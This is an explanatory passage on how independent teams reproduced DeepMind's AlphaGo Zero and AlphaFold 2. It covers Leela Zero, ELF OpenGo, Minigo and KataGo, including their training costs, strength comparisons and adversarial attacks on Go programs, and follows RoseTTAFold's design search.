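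Leela Zero also got help from Facebook, which released a stronger network of its own on 2 May 2018. Two days later, Pascutto announced in *Message by Facebook AI group* (2018), a mailing-list thread that Ingo Althöfer had started, that his project had converted this network to Leela Zero's format. According to Wu, Leela Zero trained at various points on games played by Facebook's networks, and probably learned faster as a result. Its progress after May 2018 therefore can't show how quickly volunteers would have improved the program on their own.

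The project later moved up to 40 blocks and 256 filters, the size of DeepMind's largest network. The forum thread *LZ's progression* records a match in which the 200th network, which was this size, easily beat the last 15-block network. By December 2019 progress had stalled. Sigaty (2019), in *End of Leela Zero Development January 31 2020?*, passed on Pascutto's message that volunteers had generated 500,000 games without producing a better network. Pascutto lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, one last time. He also said he lacked the time and energy for a second run and planned to close the server at the end of January. Within five days three new networks had passed the test, and the project continued until the server shut down in 2021.

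### Facebook's ELF OpenGo

Facebook's researchers had far more hardware than Pascutto, and they already had a Go program called DarkForest and a platform called ELF for training programs to play games. Even so, Yuandong Tian, who led the project, considered AlphaGo Zero hard to reproduce. In his slides, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, he sums up DeepMind's AlphaGo series as "Impressive Results, No code, No model" and complains that the papers lack details.

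Facebook (2018) released its program, ELF OpenGo, under a licence that allows almost any use, about six and a half months after the AlphaGo Zero paper and five months after the AlphaZero preprint. The team had trained the network in April with a mixture of the two published procedures, but it could not repeat the run because it had changed the code during training. The project timeline in Tian's slides therefore includes a stage called "Reproduce our own progress!", in which the team had to redo the work in a form that others could follow.

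*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the clean run, which used 2,000 GPUs to play games and eight to train a network of 20 blocks and 256 filters. The run produced about 20 million games in 16 days, and the network reached superhuman strength after nine days. These figures are consistent. Each GPU played roughly one move per second, so 2,000 of them would play about 2.8 billion moves in 16 days, or about 140 per game, which is a reasonable average when programs resign lost games early.

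The researchers followed AlphaZero, which has no 400-game test and always plays with the newest network. They had begun with AlphaGo Zero's procedure, in which the machines stop and discard their unfinished games whenever a better network arrives. This worked badly on Facebook's hardware. Each GPU played many games at once to use its full capacity, so a single game took about an hour, while a new network came out every 10 to 15 minutes. When the team let games continue and switched networks partway through, it generated games more than five times as fast. In a small comparison, the team trained one network with each procedure for 12 hours on the same hardware, and the AlphaZero version won all 100 games.

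DeepMind's papers left several settings open. Tian and colleagues list what each paper gave and what they chose:

| Setting | AlphaGo Zero paper | AlphaZero paper | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_puct, the exploration constant | Not stated | Not stated | 1.5 |
| Virtual loss | Not stated | Not stated | 1.0 |
| Number of recent games to train on | 500,000 | Not stated | 500,000 |
| Hardware for self-play | Not stated | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs |

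The team tried several values of c_puct in preliminary experiments, then compared three of them in shortened training runs. The best was 1.5. Wu later used 1.1 for KataGo, so there is probably no single right value.

Virtual loss lets a program run many simulations at once. Without it, simulations that start at the same time would all follow the same path, because none would have a result yet. The program records a temporary loss for each move that a simulation is exploring, so that other simulations try different moves, and removes it when the real result arrives. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero*, an essay on the method, estimates that this lets the search use about 50 times as much parallel computing. Tian and colleagues tested different sizes of virtual loss in matches against their default of 1.0. A value of 0.5 did about as well as the default, winning 49% of games, but 2.0 won only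 32% and 0.1 only 22%.

The paper is also unclear about the training targets. After move 30, DeepMind's program plays the most visited move, but the target π for those positions could either put all its probability on that move or stay proportional to the visit counts. The ELF team kept it proportional for every move.

Other problems came from the implementation rather than from missing settings. Like DeepMind's network, ELF OpenGo's used batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers to a standard average and spread. Most software keeps running estimates of the numbers' original average and spread, and updates them gradually during training. In ELF OpenGo these estimates lagged behind the changing network and weakened it, until the team began recalculating them after every 1,000 training steps. In another case, a mistake gave the move-prediction term of the loss only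 1/362 of its proper weight. Such a mistake is hard to spot because the program keeps learning for a while. This program still reached amateur dan level, but then improved extremely slowly.

Outsiders also wondered why training was so stable. Programs that learn by trial and error often forget what they have learned, and self-play can stop making progress if each version learns only to beat the previous one. In an online Q&A after the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, one participant complained that it hardly discussed stability. David Silver replied that AlphaGo Zero's approach differs considerably from the usual algorithms. Tian and colleagues, however, found large swings in strength during training, even late in the run, and concluded that researchers still did not fully understand the method.

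The ELF team had to spend time on experiments to fill the gaps in the papers, but none of the gaps stopped the project. The team could test virtual loss by playing ordinary matches, without any new training. Testing c_puct required new training runs, which were easy for a team with 2,000 GPUs but would have been a serious expense for almost anyone else.

### Minigo and PhoenixGo

A group of Go enthusiasts built Minigo with some resources from Google, including access to its machines. According to Minigo's documentation, the project had no connection with DeepMind. The group started from MuGo, Brian Lee's implementation of the first AlphaGo paper, and added the changes in the AlphaGo Zero paper. They wanted to write readable code that others could learn from, not to build the strongest program, and they published their data and results along the way.

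The workshop paper *Minigo* (2019) reports a ten-day run on 800 Cloud TPUs, which Google rents to the public. The run used about 22 TPU-years of computation. By the end of it, Minigo could play evenly with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

Minigo's earlier runs had gone less smoothly, and its developers had some of the same problems as Facebook. In one early run, batch normalisation was broken for the first 50 to 100 generations of the network, and the developers could not tell whether the damage was permanent. For the next run, they went back to the 250th network and trained again from there, partly because, according to Minigo's log, they had changed their minds about whether the target π should put all its probability on one move. The ELF team had found DeepMind's paper ambiguous on this point. The restarted run still lacked virtual losses.

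Both teams lost time on the same unclear passage and on batch normalisation, a standard component. DeepMind's code would have clarified the passage at once, but it might not have solved the batch normalisation problem, which the ELF team traced to how common software handles that component.

Tencent kept its Go program Fine Art closed but released a second one, PhoenixGo, in 2018. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes PhoenixGo as an implementation of the AlphaGo Zero design with a publicly available trained network. Tian and colleagues judged it about as strong as Leela Zero.

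### How KataGo cut the cost

KataGo began as a private project of David Wu, who works at the trading firm Jane Street. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a Jane Street blog post that accompanied the first version of his paper, Wu explains that AlphaGo and AlphaZero prompted him to experiment with neural networks for Go. He soon had ideas that he could test only with self-play, which was too expensive for a hobby, and Jane Street helped pay for it.

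The first serious run, in February 2019, lasted seven days on up to 35 GPUs. In May and June, after fixing major bugs, Wu restarted training from scratch. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that the new run overtook the old one in just over three days. The new run ended after 19 days with a program slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo.

Both projects used the same model of GPU, Nvidia's V100, so their costs are easy to compare. KataGo used about 27 GPUs on average:

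27 GPUs × 19 days = 513 GPU-days ≈ 1.4 GPU-years.

Facebook's run took 16 days, but the network it chose as its best came from a point somewhat before the end, so Wu counts 13 to 14 days:

2,000 GPUs × 13.5 days = 27,000 GPU-days ≈ 74 GPU-years.

The ratio is 74 / 1.4, or about 53. Wu also estimated the computation by counting network evaluations, weighted by network size, and again found a factor of about 50.

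| Training run | Chips | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, DeepMind's main Go run | 5,000 TPUs | Several | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo, up to its best network | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 | 74 GPU-years |
| Minigo | 800 TPUs | 10 | 22 TPU-years |
| KataGo, June 2019 | About 27 GPUs | 19 | 1.4 GPU-years |

The saving over DeepMind and Minigo is harder to quantify than the saving over Facebook, because a TPU-year and a GPU-year represent different amounts of computation. Tian and colleagues cite a 2018 benchmark in which one TPU did about as much work as eight V100s, but AlphaZero generated its games on an older generation of TPU.

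To find out which of his changes mattered, Wu trained several more versions for about two days each, leaving out one technique at a time. He then estimated how much longer each version needed to reach a given strength.

The largest effect came from having the network predict more than the winner. In AlphaGo Zero, the network learns only who won from the result of a 200-move game. If a player lost because the network misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show where the mistake was. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board, so training can correct its judgement of that corner directly. Without these extra predictions, training took 1.65 times as long. The Taiwanese laboratory behind CGI had published a similar idea in 2017, for a network that did not learn by AlphaGo Zero's loop.

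A change to the network that Wu calls *global pooling* was nearly as important. The layers of a Go network normally combine information only from neighbouring points, so one side of the board can influence the other only after many layers. At several places in KataGo's network, extra layers calculate averages and maximums over the whole board and pass them to every point. This helps with *ko*, a situation where the rules forbid immediately recapturing a stone, so the right local move depends on threats elsewhere. Without global pooling, training took 1.60 times as long.

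Wu also dealt with a conflict between the two things the network has to learn. To predict results well, it needs many finished games, and short searches produce these cheaply. To predict moves well, it needs long searches, because a short one rarely finds anything the network didn't already suggest. KataGo mixes the two. On a quarter of the turns, chosen at random, it runs a full search of up to 1,000 simulations and keeps the position for training. On the other turns it searches up to 200 and only plays the move. The average is

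0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 200 = 400 simulations per move.

KataGo can thus play about two and a half games with the computation needed for one game in which every move gets a full search, and it still trains only on the results of full searches. The saving is a factor of 1.37.

Three other changes contributed. KataGo's network receives some facts about Go as input, such as which stones an opponent could capture in a *ladder*, a forced sequence that can run across the whole board. Together with two small shortcuts at the end of the game, these inputs cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 1.55. ELF OpenGo, which did not receive such inputs, never fully mastered ladders. Training the network to also predict the opponent's reply, an idea Wu took from Facebook's DarkForest, cut computation by a factor of 1.30. A better way of exploring unusual moves, without teaching the network to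 imitate the bad ones, cut it by a factor of 1.25.

If the effects are independent, they multiply:

1.65 × 1.60 × 1.55 × 1.37 × 1.30 × 1.25 ≈ 9.1.

This leaves a factor of more than five to explain. Wu suspects that the short tests understate the gains, because several techniques helped more as the runs went on. He also attributes some of the difference to engineering. Another likely reason is that KataGo, like Leela Zero, started with small networks, while Facebook trained at full size from the start. For the first 18 hours, KataGo used a network with 6 blocks and 96 filters, which takes about 4% as much computation to evaluate as its final network with 20 blocks and 256 filters.

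KataGo's low cost doesn't mean DeepMind could have trained AlphaGo Zero for the same amount in 2017, because Wu had DeepMind's papers, knew what had worked for CGI, Facebook and Leela Zero, and could measure his progress against finished programs. He also published his code, networks and training data, and several people soon used them to train programs from scratch to strong amateur level or better in days on a single GPU.

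The third run, from December 2019 to June 2020, was much longer. According to KataGo's history of its runs, it lasted 157 days and used 28 GPUs for the first two weeks, then 36, then about 46 from day 38. This comes to about 18 GPU-years, still only a quarter of what Facebook had used. By the end, KataGo was clearly stronger than Leela Zero.

On 28 November 2020, a few months before Leela Zero's server closed, Wu opened KataGo's training to volunteers. The run is still going in late 2026. By mid-November, KataGo's training site listed 1,520 contributors and 106 million training games, more than three times as many as in DeepMind's longest AlphaGo Zero run. Only 62 people contributed in the latest week, and they produced about 400,000 games.

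KataGo has also moved away from DeepMind's network design. In July 2026 its developers released the first official version with transformers, networks built around attention, and in late August the volunteers began switching to them for self-play. The developers say the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones, and they think training problems are still limiting the networks.

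## Did the later programs reach AlphaGo's strength?

DeepMind retired AlphaGo without releasing it, so other teams could not test their programs against it directly. DeepMind tested AlphaGo against older programs such as Crazy Stone and Pachi, but there is no known game between any version of AlphaGo and Fine Art, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo or KataGo. Every claim that one of these later programs equals AlphaGo therefore rests on indirect evidence: results against professionals, matches among the later programs, and comparisons with the ratings and games that DeepMind published.

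### Games against professionals

Facebook ran the best-documented test. In spring 2018 it matched an early version of ELF OpenGo, trained that April, against four South Korean professionals: Kim Ji-seok (then third in the world), Shin Jin-seo (fifth), Park Yeonghun (23rd) and Choi Cheolhan (30th). Each played five games. ELF OpenGo ran on a single GPU and took 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 simulations. The professionals had no time limit. Most games lasted three to four hours, and the longest took more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered them a significant bonus for winning. The program led 14–0 when *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced its release, and it finished 20–0.

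A program that wins each game with probability 0.83 has about one chance in forty of winning 20 in a row (0.83^20 ≈ 0.024). *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) therefore puts the lower limit of ELF OpenGo's true winning rate against these players at about 83%, a lead of 275 Elo points.

The evidence from games against humans is no better for AlphaGo itself. A program exactly as good as Lee Sedol would have had a 19% chance (6/32) of winning at least four games out of five, so the match in Seoul could have overstated AlphaGo's strength. AlphaGo's 60 online wins around New Year 2017 imply a winning rate of at least 94%, by the same calculation as for ELF OpenGo, but those were fast games.

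Once a program wins every game against human players, you can't tell from those games how much stronger it is. A program could go 20–0 whether it was slightly stronger than the AlphaGo version that beat Lee or as strong as AlphaGo Zero.

Handicap games can measure larger gaps in strength than even games, which is why Fine Art's win over Ke Jie in January 2018, after giving him two stones, was striking. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, who had lost all five of his even games to ELF OpenGo, received a two-stone handicap in three games against KataGo. He lost the first and won the other two, according to Lantz's *go lives*. This suggests that KataGo's lead over the best human is around two stones, though three games are few and programs of this kind often play handicap games badly. AlphaGo's public games against professionals were all even, so there is no AlphaGo handicap result to compare.

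### Matches between programs

Programs can play each other thousands of times, so their relative strength is much easier to measure. The Elo formula, turned around, gives the lead d that corresponds to a winning rate p:

d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

The early version of ELF OpenGo won 980 games and lost 18 against Leela Zero's network of 25 April 2018, with 50 seconds per move for both sides. That is a winning rate of 98.2%, so

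d = 400 × log₁₀(0.982 / 0.018) ≈ 400 × 1.74 ≈ 700.

Scores this lopsided give only a rough estimate of the lead. Facebook first announced a score of 200–0, then found that a flaw in the test had given Leela Zero less time. It repeated the test and the score was 198–2. By the formula, 198–2 means a lead of about 800 points, 100 more than in the longer match between the same two programs.

Facebook's final network was about 150 points stronger than the early version. In 2019 Wu played KataGo against this final network in three 400-game matches, on the same type of GPU. KataGo won 239 games when both sides ran 1,600 simulations per move, and 246 and 254 in the two matches with equal time. These scores imply leads of 69 to 96 points, give or take about 36. Wu also found that Leela Zero's latest networks were much stronger than ELF OpenGo. But both sides ran the same number of simulations in that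 comparison, which favours Leela Zero because its network was twice as deep and took longer to run. By the end of its next training run, in June 2020, KataGo was several hundred points stronger than Leela Zero, according to KataGo's documentation.

The order of the open programs is therefore fairly clear, but none of these matches connects them to AlphaGo. Older programs could in principle provide a connection, and Wang and colleagues used them to estimate the strength of a proprietary copy of AlphaZero, trained with the original code, at 800 simulations per move. No human had played it, so they worked from its results against older programs whose approximate human rank was known. Their estimates varied by more than 600 points on a rating scale for professionals, depending on which older program they started from. Starting from Pachi put AlphaZero at 3,813, just below the world's top player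 at 3,845. Starting from Pachi with a longer search gave 3,419, and starting from GNU Go, a still weaker program, gave 3,174, or roughly 300th in the world.

Hardware complicates the comparison further, because two programs with equally good networks could differ greatly in strength if each ran on its owner's machines. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the number of simulations made ELF OpenGo about 200 points stronger, although the gain shrank for Black in longer searches. On DeepMind's hardware, AlphaZero ran about 960,000 simulations in a one-minute move, twelve times as many as ELF OpenGo ran in its games against the professionals. Twelve times is about 3.6 doublings, which at 200 points each would add roughly 700 points.

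### Why DeepMind's ratings are hard to use

KataGo's and Leela Zero's Elo ratings can't be compared directly with the 5,185 that DeepMind reported for AlphaGo Zero, because Elo ratings describe only the gaps between players in one pool. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating wouldn't change the predicted results of their games, so each project can choose its own zero point. In one of Wu's experiments, KataGo was rated 1,329 after two days of training, when it already played at about the level of a human professional. On DeepMind's scale, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, also a professional, was rated 3,144. Wu warns that the ratings in this experiment can't even be compared directly with other ratings in the same paper.

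Self-play also inflates ratings. Suppose a project trains ten new networks, and each wins 60% of its games against the one before. Each step adds 70 points, so the last network is rated 700 points above the starting one and should beat it in 98% of games. But if each network improved partly by learning to exploit its predecessor, the last one may win far less often than that. Tian and colleagues saw signs of this in ELF OpenGo's training. At one stage the program got weaker for a while, which showed up in a tournament among all the saved networks but not in the self-play rating. Comparing the same networks at shorter intervals also produced a higher final rating.

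Silver and colleagues at DeepMind tied their scale to earlier ratings of older programs and included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to keep AlphaGo's ratings from being unrealistically high. This makes the scale more meaningful, but there were very few human games, and they involved only the two weakest versions, so the ratings of the later versions depend on games between AlphaGo programs.

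Go players have tried to compare the programs anyway. In the forum thread *Bot strength* (2020), one user defended a table that rated AlphaGo's versions alongside later programs, saying that its maker had done the best he could without direct comparisons and had meant it only for fun. Another user believed, "without solid proof", that Leela Zero and KataGo were stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee, because the alternatives they gave to its moves looked convincing. Leela Zero and DeepMind's teaching tool, which shows a later AlphaGo's analysis, also both rated one of that AlphaGo's moves in the second game against Lee as a mistake.

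Reviews like this are somewhat circular, since a program usually rates its own moves above others. The agreement with DeepMind's tool is better evidence because Leela Zero's developers had no part in that analysis. But a review can show only that a program made mistakes, and we can't calculate a reliable winning rate from them.

### Which AlphaGo?

"AlphaGo-level" can mean at least three programs of very different strength. DeepMind rated the version that beat Lee Sedol more than 1,400 points below AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's paper gives no separate rating for the version that beat Ke Jie, but it was probably close in strength to the one that won 60 online games a few months earlier.

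| Target | DeepMind's rating | Probably passed by | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version that beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | Fine Art in 2017, ELF OpenGo by May 2018 | High |
| Version that beat Ke Jie, May 2017 | About 4,858 | Leela Zero or KataGo in 2019–2020 | Moderate |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days, October 2017 | 5,185 | KataGo in 2020–2022 | Fairly low |

The case for the first row is strong. Fine Art was regularly beating champions by early 2017, and ELF OpenGo later beat four top professionals without losing a game. ELF OpenGo used the same design as the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, which after 36 hours of training had overtaken the AlphaGo that beat Lee. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0, using four TPUs to its opponent's 48.

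The other two rows depend on the assumption that ELF OpenGo's rating was about 4,500. Tian and colleagues describe it as "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size. Wang and colleagues estimate from DeepMind's training curve that AlphaGo Zero, with a network of that size, was rated about 4,500 after three days of training. On that assumption, the version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie was some 360 points ahead of ELF OpenGo, and the final AlphaGo Zero was nearly 700 ahead.

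KataGo's lead of less than 100 points in 2019 would not have been enough for either. Leela Zero's larger networks may have passed the AlphaGo version that played Ke Jie that year, and KataGo probably had by June 2020, when it was several hundred points ahead of Leela Zero. Fine Art may have passed it sooner, but Tencent published too little to tell.

The best evidence on whether later programs reached AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from a later KataGo network. Estimates by Wang and colleagues imply that the strongest network of 2022, with 512 simulations per move, was about 940 points ahead of the 2019 network with 1,600. Adding the 2019 network's lead over ELF OpenGo puts the 2022 network about 1,020 points ahead of ELF OpenGo. Even if a third of that lead is inflation, the 2022 network would be about level with AlphaGo Zero. Wang and colleagues think the latest KataGo is probably stronger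 than AlphaGo Zero, but they note that nobody has compared them directly.

Other teams took one to two years to match the version that made AlphaGo famous, and probably three to five years to match the strongest program DeepMind described.

### Programs that beat KataGo and lose to beginners

These comparisons all assume that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. Wang and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly. They trained a program, which they call an adversary, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

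The first adversary exploited a scoring rule in the ruleset the researchers used, which gives a player no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, however hopeless those stones are. The adversary left a few stones in KataGo's territory. When KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game and gave the adversary the win. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played straight from its network with little or no search.

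The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness. This adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. A human player would see the danger and could easily save the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the last move.

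This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to beat any human. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion simulations in each of five positions from lost games where it could still have won, and it chose a losing move every time.

By the Elo formula, a win rate of 97.3% puts the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo. But when the researchers let the public play it on the KGS server, it ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a novice, and a researcher who was a beginner at Go also beat it. A single rating scale can't describe these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional in ordinary games, and almost any club player beats the adversary.

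Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a novice should win almost no games. People can use the strategy much more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Fine Art, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds Golaxy to the list.

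Nobody outside DeepMind can test AlphaGo itself. But Wang and colleagues cite a study in which Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against the copy of AlphaZero mentioned above. The opponent won 65% of games when the copy ran 800 simulations per move. DeepMind's programs therefore probably have serious weaknesses too, though not necessarily this one. If so, the later teams may have reproduced some of AlphaGo's weaknesses along with its strength.

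In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to work on the problem by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Tseng and colleagues trained it further, a new version won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even at 65,536 simulations per move. They also tried nine rounds in which KataGo and the adversary took turns training. The final KataGo rarely lost to earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it with the same number of simulations.

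Wu had suggested that the weakness might arise because convolutional networks, the usual type in Go programs, process the board locally. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top professionals, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games. KataGo's recent switch to transformers may therefore not fix the weakness.

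A mixed design may help somewhat. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two types of layer and tested the network on 24 games from the earlier study. The estimated chance that the attack would succeed fell from 70% to 24%. But they did not train a new adversary against their network, and new adversaries beat every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested.

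Judged by their winning records, the later programs have matched AlphaGo against opponents who play more or less normally. Those records are weaker evidence that the programs understand the game as well as their results suggest. ELF OpenGo misread ladders, which beginners learn early, in some of its wins against professionals. According to Jane Street, all modern programs also failed at one famous Go problem until Wu trained KataGo on that problem alone for a week with 28 GPUs.

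## How did RoseTTAFold come close to AlphaFold 2 before the paper?

Most of the Go teams worked from a full DeepMind paper, but researchers who wanted to match AlphaFold 2 had only its results and an outline until 15 July 2021. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used these to build RoseTTAFold, a neural network that predicted the structures of the CASP14 proteins better than any entry except AlphaFold 2. The laboratory posted a preprint in mid-June 2021, about six and a half months after DeepMind's conference talk and a month before its paper.

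### What the laboratory already had

Baker's group had been among the best at CASP for years. Its main tool at CASP14 was trRosetta, a program it had published earlier in 2020. Mohammed AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* calls trRosetta very similar to the first AlphaFold. DeepMind's researchers had presented that system at CASP13, in 2018, where they gave two talks with enough detail for many groups to reproduce the results right away and answered questions at a poster session. It is uncertain how much trRosetta drew on those talks, since several groups were already using deep learning to predict distances between amino acids.

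Anishchenko, Baek and colleagues explain how trRosetta works in their CASP14 slides, *Tertiary structure (TS) prediction and refinement from Baker groups*. The program starts from an MSA (the aligned sequences of related proteins) and reduces it to statistics on how much each position varies and how strongly each pair of positions varies together. A convolutional network then treats the table of pairs like an image, combining each entry with its neighbours. For every pair of amino acids, it predicts the distance between them and five angles that describe how they are turned relative to each other. Finally, PyRosetta, a version of the laboratory's older modelling software, folds a chain to fit these predictions as closely as possible.

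For CASP14 the team added a second version of trRosetta that also used templates, which are known structures of similar proteins. A network called trRefine combined the results, and another, DeepAccNet, estimated where each model was likely to be wrong. The new automatic server averaged a GDT_TS of 59.8, compared with 44.7 for a server the laboratory had left unchanged since CASP12. Two entries in which researchers also intervened manually averaged 66.9 and 66.5, and one of them ranked second among all groups. AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

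The server did poorly on hard targets, often because it had too few related sequences. The organisers had split one large viral protein into several targets, and the server found only one to three sequences for each. When the researchers searched with the whole protein and added metagenomes (DNA read from environmental samples), they found more than 2,000. Anishchenko and colleagues concluded that there had been no good reason to leave the extra sequences out of the server.

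### What DeepMind told the conference

According to the CASP (2020) meeting programme, John Jumper of DeepMind had half an hour on 1 December 2020 to present AlphaFold 2. Baker's group had described its own methods 50 minutes earlier in the same session. AlQuraishi found Jumper's talk full of ideas but almost without detail. He thought that if DeepMind withheld the details, it could lose the goodwill it had won in 2018, and he hoped it would post its paper as a preprint.

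The ideas were still useful. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, the paper on RoseTTAFold, list five that they took from the conference:

1. The network reads the aligned sequences themselves. Statistics about pairs of positions describe the average member of a protein family, so they can miss what is particular to the protein in question.
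2. Attention replaces convolution, so the network can directly relate two amino acids that are far apart on the chain but may touch in the folded protein.
3. The network has two tracks, one for the sequences and one for the pairs, and repeatedly updates each from the other. If it comes to suspect that two parts of the chain touch, it can reread the sequences with that in mind and then improve its guess.
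4. A further network refines the positions of the atoms directly. It is *equivariant*, which means that turning or moving the input turns or moves the output in the same way.
5. The whole system learns *end to end*. Training compares the final structure with the measured one and uses the error to adjust the weights in every layer, back to the first.

The fourth idea can be written as

f(Rx + t) = R f(x) + t,

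where x stands for the positions of the atoms, R for a rotation, t for a shift and f for the network. A protein has no natural top or front. Without this property, a network would have to learn separately how to correct the same protein in every orientation.

*Protein sequence-to-structure learning* (Laine, Eismann and colleagues, 2021), a review of the methods at CASP14, explains the advantage of the fifth idea. A network that predicts an intermediate quantity accurately can still produce a bad structure. Small errors in the angles along the chain, for instance, add up. By simple geometry, an error of one degree in one angle moves an atom 100 ångströms away by about 1.7 ångströms, and a protein has hundreds of such angles. A network trained on the final coordinates learns to avoid the errors that damage the structure most.

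DeepMind's slides, *AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020), contain somewhat more than these five points. They list all the sequence and structure databases used and note that the network takes up to four templates. A diagram shows the sequence track and the pair track updating each other through attention. The slides describe the protein's backbone as a "gas of 3-D rigid bodies", meaning that the network moves each amino acid as a separate rigid piece and has to learn that the pieces form a chain. At the end, a conventional physics program removes small violations of chemistry, such as overlapping atoms. DeepMind's short abstract in the CASP book of abstracts adds that reading the full MSA helped most for proteins with few known relatives.

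Other researchers could not have rebuilt the system from this. AlQuraishi, who had worked on similar networks for years, couldn't tell how many rounds of updates the two tracks went through or how the network got from distances to its first set of coordinates. Demis Hassabis had also said that the trained system needed 5 to 40 GPUs for hours to days to predict each protein's structure, which puzzled AlQuraishi because nothing in the architecture as he understood it required so much computing power.

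Most of the ideas, however, had some precedent in published work:

| Idea in the talk | Earlier or parallel published work | Use in RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sequences directly | rawMSA and CopulaNet, two programs that predict contacts or distances | Yes, with up to 1,000 sequences |
| Attention | Standard in language models | Yes |
| Two tracks that update each other | Only simpler schemes | Yes, with a third track added |
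| Equivariant refinement | SE(3)-Transformer, a general-purpose network from 2020 | Yes, with the published network |
| End-to-end learning | A 2019 network by AlQuraishi and one by John Ingraham's team | In one of two versions |

The earlier end-to-end networks had not been competitive, which AlQuraishi attributes to the limited evolutionary information they used. The literature alone would have given a laboratory little reason to try end-to-end learning, let alone all five ideas together. The talk narrowed the choice, and the CASP14 scores showed that the combination could work very well.

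### The search for a design

Minkyung Baek, the RoseTTAFold paper's first author, had been in the laboratory's CASP14 team. Baek and colleagues write that, without a published method, they tried many ways of passing information between the parts of the network. Their supplement gives scores for twelve designs:

| Design | Loss (lower is better) | Contact accuracy | Cα-lDDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Statistics from the MSA, convolution | 5.56 | 54% | – |
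| 2. Sequences read directly, convolution | 5.49 | 56% | – |
| 3. Sequences read directly, attention | 5.14 | 58% | – |
| 4. Two tracks, first attempt | 5.54 | 54% | – |
| 5. Different route from pairs to sequences | 5.18 | 58% | – |
| 6. Different way of merging new and old pair information | 5.01 | 60% | – |
| 7. Attention pooled over all sequences | 4.84 | 62% | – |
| 8. Same design, larger network | 4.50 | 67% | – |
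| 9. Equivariant layers added at the end | 4.54 | 67% | 0.70 |
| 10. Three tracks, structure updated too early | 4.63 | 64% | 0.68 |
| 11. Three tracks, structure updated last | 4.36 | 69% | 0.72 |
| 12. Equivariant layers added at the end | 4.39 | 69% | 0.77 |

The loss measures how badly a network predicts the distances and angles between amino acids. For a protein with L amino acids, the researchers measure contact accuracy by taking the L contacts that the network predicts most confidently between distant parts of the chain and counting how many are real. Cα-lDDT scores the finished structure from 0 to 1 by how well the distances between nearby amino acids match the measured ones.

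Design 1 resembles trRosetta in its input and its use of convolution. Reading the sequences directly improved contact accuracy by only two percentage points, and switching to attention added two more. The team considered two tracks the most distinctive feature of AlphaFold 2, but when it then built its first two-track network, accuracy fell back to 54%.

The problem was how information passed from the pair track to the sequence track. DeepMind's diagram showed that it did, but the Baker laboratory had to find a way that worked. Its first attempt used cross-attention, a standard technique for retrieving relevant items from one set of data to update another. The next design turned the pair information directly into attention weights, so that when the network updated one amino acid in the sequences, it drew mostly on the amino acids it predicted to be close by in the folded protein. This restored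 the lost four points.

A team that had come up with the two-track idea on its own might have given up after design 4. The Baker laboratory knew that a two-track network had worked for DeepMind, so it had good reason to suspect its implementation before doubting the idea. Baek and colleagues do not say whether they reasoned this way. Still, this is one of the more concrete ways a demonstration could save time even when it leaves out the details.

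Making the two-track network bigger raised contact accuracy from 62% to 67%. This was the largest single gain among the two-track designs, not counting gains that only recovered accuracy lost in a failed attempt, and it was probably the least inventive change. The two-track network was by then 13 points ahead of the trRosetta-like design, and Baek and colleagues report that it also did considerably better than trRosetta on the CASP14 targets.

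The third track was the laboratory's own addition. In AlphaFold 2, as DeepMind had presented it, the network worked on three-dimensional coordinates only after it had finished with the sequences and pairs. Baek and colleagues suspected that the coordinates could help earlier, so they added a track for them that exchanges information with the other two. Contact accuracy was worse than with two tracks if the network updated the structure before the sequence and pair tracks had exchanged information, but rose to 69% if it updated the structure last.

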